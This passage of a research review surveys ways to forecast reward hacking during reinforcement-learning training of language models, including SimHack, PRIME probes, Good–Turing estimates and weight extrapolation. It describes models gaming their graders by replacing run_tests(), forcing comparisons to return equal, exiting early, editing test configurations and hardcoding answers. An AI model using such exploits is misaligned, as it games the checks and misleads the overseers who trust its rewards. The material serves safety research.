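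Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the forecast can fail badly when the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt. In an experiment where models had to keep a password secret, 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and extending it does not reveal the attacks. A developer planning a training run can reduce this risk, because the training prompts already exist and the sample can include some of every known kind.

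### Exploits nobody has listed

The methods so far estimate the probability of a behaviour that the forecaster can recognise. If a second, trusted grader can tell real solutions from false ones, as in the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, direct sampling can estimate the total probability of all exploits, and the 3/n bound applies to that total. But a developer may also want to know how much of the total comes from types of exploit that haven't appeared yet.

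The Good–Turing estimate answers this from the types that appeared exactly once. According to *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the Enigma codes in the Second World War. If f<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen exactly once in n rollouts, the estimated probability that the next rollout contains an unseen type is

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

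If we removed one rollout from the sample, its type would be new to the remaining rollouts only if that type had appeared exactly once. The share of rollouts whose type appears only once therefore estimates how often a further rollout would show a new type.

For example, reviewers might find 59 exploits in 10,000 rollouts. Forty copy expected answers, 12 skip tests, three end the program early, and the other four are each of a different type. The estimated probability that a new rollout contains an unseen type is 4/10,000, or 0.04%. At that rate, about 20 rollouts in a run of 51,200 would contain exploit types missing from the sample. The estimate doesn't show what those exploits are or how many types there are.

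It can also be imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. With 10,000 rollouts, that means a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is 20 times the estimate in the example. The error is usually much smaller when a few common types account for nearly all rollouts.

*STADS* applies the estimate to fuzzing, in which testers run a program on many automatically generated inputs. If no input has caused an error yet, an error would be something new, so the probability that the next input causes one is at most the probability of seeing anything new, which Good–Turing estimates. A developer could apply the same method to rollouts by grouping them according to behaviour, such as which files they change and which commands they run, and reading an example from each group. If 150 behaviours each occur only once in 10,000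 rollouts, the next rollout has an estimated 1.5% probability of showing an unseen behaviour, and so at most about a 1.5% probability of showing an unseen exploit. This bound is much looser than 3/n, but it doesn't require a grader that recognises every exploit.

The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers sort exploits into categories. If they put every kind of test tampering into one category, a new kind won't count as new, and the estimate will be too low. The sample must also come from the same prompts and sampling settings as the run.

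Both Good–Turing and the 3/n bound require independent attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the attempts weren't independent because models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. After a model had found and used the hidden solution once, it was almost certain to do so again. Twenty such sequences contain 200 games but only 20 independent attempts. If no game contains an exploit, the upper bound is about 14% per sequence, whereas treating the games as independent would give 1.5% per game. Treating them as independent can also make the Good–Turing estimate too low, because an exploit repeated five times in one sequence no longer counts as a type seen once.

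### When training changes the probability

A bound on the starting policy covers the whole run only if training doesn't make the exploit more likely before the run first samples it. This is hard to guarantee because all prompts share the same weights. Khalifa and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B cheated on ordinary programming problems 3% of the time after fine-tuning and 17% of the time after reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzles, although that training contained none of these problems. Deng and colleagues include this kind of effect in their model of reward hacking, with a term for how much reinforcing an exploit on one prompt raises its probability on others.

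The probability can also fall, for example when honest solutions replace other outputs. If an exploit's probability starts at 0.00001 and rises steadily to ten times that by the end of the 51,200-rollout run, the chance that it appears at least once is about 94%, compared with 40% if the probability stays constant. If the probability falls steadily to a tenth of its starting value, the chance is about 25%. A developer who thinks training could raise the probability tenfold needs up to ten times as many clean samples for the same assurance, or three million instead of 300,000 in the first example.

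## Predicting when an exploit takes over a run

Even with an exact starting probability, a developer couldn't predict when an exploit will take over, because every training step can change the exploit's probability on many prompts at once. Deng and colleagues address this with SimHack, a program that uses a few low-compute training runs to estimate how an exploit spreads, then simulates a higher-compute run many times without training the larger model.

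It predicts the onset,

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\},$$

where H<sub>t</sub> is the share of rollouts at step t that contain the exploit. A run that never reaches one half counts as having its onset at the last step. Onset is a late milestone, since almost half of the rollouts may already contain the exploit one step earlier. Repeated runs of one recipe reach it at different steps, so the forecast is a distribution of onsets and not a single number.

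Prime Intellect's keyword experiments suggested that a hack's starting rate could predict how soon it takes off. In Deng and colleagues' runs, however, the starting rate alone didn't determine when a hack took off, so SimHack takes the whole training recipe as input: the starting model, the prompts and their order, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

### How the simulation works

For each training prompt, SimHack tracks the probabilities that a rollout is correct, hacks, or does something else, such as failing honestly. It does not model the network's weights. The starting values come from sampling the untrained model 1,024 times on each prompt. If every prompt had Qwen3-4B's starting exploit rate of 0.09%, about 40% of prompts would still show no exploit in that many samples. SimHack replaces estimates of zero with a small positive number, because a probability of zero could never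 grow.

Each simulated training step has four parts:

1. Pick the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. For each of them, draw as many outcomes as the recipe has rollouts, using the prompt's three probabilities.
3. Turn the outcomes' rewards into advantages, as GRPO would.
4. Update the probabilities of all prompts, including those that weren't in the batch.

The update works through two offsets per prompt, one for correct solutions and one for hacks. Both start at zero. Leaving out a term that smooths changes over several steps, each offset Δ follows

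$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t),$$

where η<sub>t</sub> follows the learning rate. The term b<sub>t</sub> is a direct push from the latest batch, while A<sub>t</sub> strengthens or weakens the change that training has already made. To get the new probabilities, SimHack multiplies each starting probability by e<sup>Δ</sup> and rescales the three so that they add up to 1.

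Suppose responses to a prompt start at 20% correct, 0.1% hacking and 79.9% other, and only the hacking offset changes. An offset of 3 raises hacking to 2%, an offset of 5 to 13%, and an offset of 7 to 52%. If the offset grows steadily, hacking therefore stays rare for a long time and then increases rapidly.

Both A<sub>t</sub> and b<sub>t</sub> depend on what happened on every prompt in the batch, so rewarding an exploit on one prompt can make hacking more likely on a prompt that the run hasn't reached yet. With 992 prompts and two behaviours, there are nearly four million possible influences of one prompt's behaviour on another's, too many to estimate separately. SimHack instead gives each behaviour on each prompt two short lists of numbers, the first for how it affects others and the second for how others affect it. The dot product of one behaviour's first list with another's second list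 gives the strength of the influence.

Deng and colleagues chose these numbers to make the outcomes in the reference runs as likely as possible. For the main test, they used ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. All ten used the same recipe, with prompts in one random order and 16 rollouts per prompt. SimHack therefore had to predict the effect of other orders and settings without any examples of them.

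The fitted influences can also help identify prompts that might start an outbreak. Deng and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly a rewarded hack on each one would raise hacking on the others. The top-ranked prompt was a grid-colouring problem, for which the model had written a program that returned the right answers to three particular inputs and zero for every other input.

### The test on eight recipes

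The targets were eight recipes for the larger Qwen3-4B, each with ten real runs. SimHack simulated 100 runs per recipe. For comparison, Deng and colleagues randomly split the ten real runs in half 100 times, each time using the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. A developer would have to train the target model five times to make a forecast this way.

| Target recipe | SimHack's error | Error from five real runs |
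|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately. The rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for five real runs.

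The zeros in the first row probably mean that neither the real nor the simulated runs reached onset. Every run would then be counted as reaching onset at the last step, so the medians would match exactly. Correctly predicting that a recipe won't reach onset is useful, but it doesn't test how well SimHack predicts when onset happens. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. If that recipe always ranked last to hack, the rank correlations for the other seven would be about 0.78 and 0.50.

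Five real runs predict five others poorly because onset varies widely between runs. If onsets followed a bell curve, two medians of five runs each would differ by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. A difference of 26.9% then implies a standard deviation of about 45% of the typical onset. Even a forecaster who knew the true median would miss the median of five new runs by about 19% on average. SimHack's error is smaller than that, which suggests either that its accuracy on these seven recipes was partly luck or that onsets don't follow a bell curve.

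Variation of this kind also occurs outside reward hacking. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a trained model's behaviour depended on its reasoning, with three runs for each of two rewards. One reward gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the variation between runs exceeded the difference between the rewards. A developer who compares two recipes with one run each may therefore be measuring mostly chance variation.

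SimHack did much less well on early onsets, which matter most for deciding how long it is safe to train. Deng and colleagues scored predictions of the step by which 20% of runs have reached onset, counting an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate. SimHack's average loss was only about 5% lower than that of five real runs, and it was higher on three of the seven informative recipes.

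### Changing the recipe to delay onset

Onset came sooner with more rollouts per prompt. This fits the earlier calculation for GRPO, in which larger groups more often contain a rare exploit. But the number of prompts per step stayed at 16, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt also raised the total from 256 to 1,024 rollouts per step. If onset came in half as many steps with 64 rollouts per prompt, it would still have taken twice as many rollouts in total.

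Training on the easiest prompts first, a common way to order training data, led to an earlier onset of the exploit than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard prompts come later, when the policy has already found an exploit and honest solutions are too rare to compete with it.

They also used SimHack to look for safer orderings. They designed several by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained with them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Accuracy before onset, counting only correct solutions without hacks, was a relative 4.7% higher. Across all eight orderings, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

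The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay is due to the simulator, because the four orderings were already attempts to delay hacking and the comparison didn't include hand-made orderings that SimHack had rated poorly. Hacking could also still begin before the run ends. If onset normally came at step 90, the delay would move it to about step 177 of a 200-step run.

### Cost and reach

SimHack's ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total. One run of the larger model takes about 49, so trying three recipes once each would take more GPU-hours than the reference runs, and running eight recipes five times each would take far more, about 1,960. The 133 hours don't include sampling the larger model to estimate its starting probabilities. Drawing 1,024 samples for each of 992 prompts produces about a million rollouts, 20 times as many as a 200-step run with 256 rollouts per step.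 But sampling takes less compute than training, and the same samples can be used for every recipe that starts from the same model.

Deng and colleagues plan to release their data, which cover 325 runs, 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million rollouts, and took about 9,000 GPU-hours to collect. Of the runs, 305 use the LeetCode loophole that lets a model replace the run_tests() function. In the other 20, passing the examples shown in the prompt is enough for full reward, and a rollout counts as a hack if it passes all of those examples and none of the other tests.

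The table covers only the first loophole. For the second, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack again on five runs of the small model and compared its predictions with five runs of the larger one, so a fit to one exploit hasn't been shown to carry over to another. It may not carry over to other model families either. The reference and target models are both Qwen3 models, and EleutherAI found that a tendency to hack spreads between coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen3 models. Estimates of how prompts influence each other that fit one family could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

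The numbers that describe influence are also specific to particular prompts, so a prompt missing from the reference runs has none. A developer therefore can't directly forecast a run on new prompts without first collecting reference runs that include them.

SimHack's biggest limitation is that it needs a detector for a known exploit, so it can't forecast the discovery of a new one. If a policy found an unknown way to make the full set of tests pass, SimHack would count the result as correct. It could then predict an improvement in honest performance while the policy was learning to cheat.

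### Asking the model about exploits during training

Once a run has started, its checkpoints provide information that was unavailable to earlier forecasts. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested whether a model's understanding of an exploitable grader gives advance warning of hacking. They call this understanding PRIME (unrelated to Prime Intellect).

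Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct was trained on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. Three exploits could raise the reward: making every comparison return "equal", ending the program early, and changing the test configuration. A rollout counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete set and less than 0.1 on the complete set.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of problems with proposed solutions. They asked it whether each solution solves the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there is a concrete way it could pass despite failing the task. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers score at least 4.

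The three abilities appeared in order. With a threshold of 0.25 for each, clear judgements about correctness emerged around step 27, predictions about the evaluator around step 47, and explanations of exploits around step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. This hack rate threshold is lower than the 50% that defines t<sub>50</sub>.

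The first stage is easy to misread because the scoring guide rewards clear, well-argued judgements whether or not they are right. At step 40, after the model had passed the threshold for that stage, its reasoning still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the output was wrong.

The combined score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Beigi and colleagues also checked whether it adds anything to the current hack rate. They grouped 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by both measures and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later:

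| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Middle PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle group | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15 to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than another checkpoint that already hacked in 15 to 30% of rollouts but had a low score. Ranking the two by their current hack rates would have put them in the wrong order.

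The table holds the current hack rate fixed, but not the step number. PRIME scores and hack rates both rise during training, so checkpoints with high scores also tend to come later. If most runs begin hacking at around the same step, a forecast based only on the step number could do fairly well. The 0.35 threshold also describes these runs, and Beigi and colleagues did not set it in advance. A developer would probably need earlier runs to choose a threshold for a new environment.

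Comparing different models is a harder test of the PRIME score, and it does only moderately well. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, while the model with 14 billion ended at 0.78 and 65%. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in these comparisons, 0.82, and hacked in only 48% of rollouts.

A high score indicates that the model can recognise and explain exploits, but the model may not be using them. Beigi and colleagues copied a checkpoint from step 180, when 40% of rollouts were hacks, and continued training it with the complete tests. Within 20 steps hacking fell to 6%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the incomplete tests 80 steps after the switch, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run. A developer who repairs a loophole and sees hacking disappear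 may therefore still have a model that would quickly exploit the next one.

The score also does not predict discovery. In one example, the model was already using the "equal" exploit at step 40 and seemed to treat it as a correct solution, long before it could reliably explain such exploits. Early, rewarded hacks may even have caused some of the rise in the score. The probe also needs examples of the exploits, so its scores apply to kinds of cheating that the experimenters have already identified.

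Measurements of the model's internal activations gave slightly earlier signs. Beigi and colleagues found activation directions that corresponded to the three abilities and became detectable around steps 22, 43 and 96. Suppressing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. However, they derived the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, so nobody could have used them at step 22 of the same run. No one has tested whether directions from one run give a warning in another.

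Other signals from training detect hacks but don't forecast them. The variance peak in Prime Intellect's runs came within two steps of takeoff. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) computes how the model's weights would change to make a given response more likely. It then uses a compressed record of that change to identify hacks among responses a checkpoint has already produced.

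### Extrapolating the weights

If training moves the weights in a straight line, a forecaster could estimate the final model from the first part of a run and check it for exploits. This straight-line estimate works well for ordinary reasoning skills. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) broke the total change in each weight matrix into separate directions. Keeping only the largest direction preserved about 99% of the reasoning performance, and that direction changed almost linearly during training. From the first 40% of a run, they predicted a model that scored 53.3% on average across six benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained model. With two other training algorithms, the predicted models scored about two points lower than the fully trained ones.

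Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, needed even less of the run. They found the main direction of change in each part of the network, fitted a straight line to the distance travelled along it, and extended the line. Using 15 to 20% of a 500-step run, they matched the fully trained accuracy on a mathematics benchmark for two models and came within 1.1 points for a third. Extending the line beyond step 500 was much less reliable:

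| Model | Steps observed | Predicted model's accuracy at step 500 | At step 750 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Observing more steps helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one, and Wei and colleagues conclude that developers must test how many steps to observe for each model family. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) argues that the main direction does not evolve linearly, which limits linear forecasts late in training.

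These studies measured accuracy, not exploits, and there is reason to expect exploits to behave differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, attribute the straight line to noise. A reward for the final answer gives little information about which words earned it, so training mostly reinforces common patterns, and rare ones are very hard to learn. As evidence, they found that adding noise to supervised training made the weights move more linearly.

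In their theory, as long as the weights have moved only a little, each update points roughly along the average gradient of the starting policy's successful rollouts. If 20% of the starting policy's rollouts are honest successes and 0.1% are successful exploits, exploits make up only 0.5% of that average, so the early direction reflects almost entirely honest learning. Once the exploit spreads, it contributes far more to the updates, and the path should bend away from the line. An exploit that the policy first samples after the observed steps contributes to the line only through related behaviours.

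A forecaster could instead extrapolate the exploit rate, but the result depends heavily on the assumed growth law. Suppose the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% in the first ten steps. Under replicator dynamics, it keeps doubling about every ten steps and reaches 50% around step 100. Under plain softmax growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the rate reaches 50% around step 20. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% also takes several thousand rollouts at each checkpoint.

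### Forecasts before and during a run

A forecast made before a run can change the recipe, while one that needs the first steps can only help a developer decide whether to stop or repair a run already under way. The methods differ as follows:

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it needs from the run | Test on exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | About ten cheaper runs on the same prompts, and a detector | Nothing | Onset for two planted loopholes |
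| PRIME score | Examples of known exploits, and probably earlier runs to set a threshold | Regular checkpoints | A lead of about 40 steps for three known exploits |
| Trend in importance-sampling estimates | A second model trained to use exploits | Two or three checkpoints | Supervised training only |
| Weight extrapolation | Nothing | Roughly the first 15 to 40% | None |

The third row is the method by which EleutherAI tried to tell whether a model was on track to learn an exploit.

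Run-to-run variance limits the accuracy of any forecast made before training. If the typical onset is step 90 and the standard deviation is 45% of that, about a third of runs will reach onset before step 50 or after step 130. SimHack can estimate that spread, but it can't predict where in it the next run will fall, because that depends on which rollouts the policy happens to sample. A developer could measure the probabilities for each prompt again at step 50 and restart the simulation from there. The new forecast would reflect the effects of the rollouts sampled in the first 50 steps, but it would require another large round of sampling.
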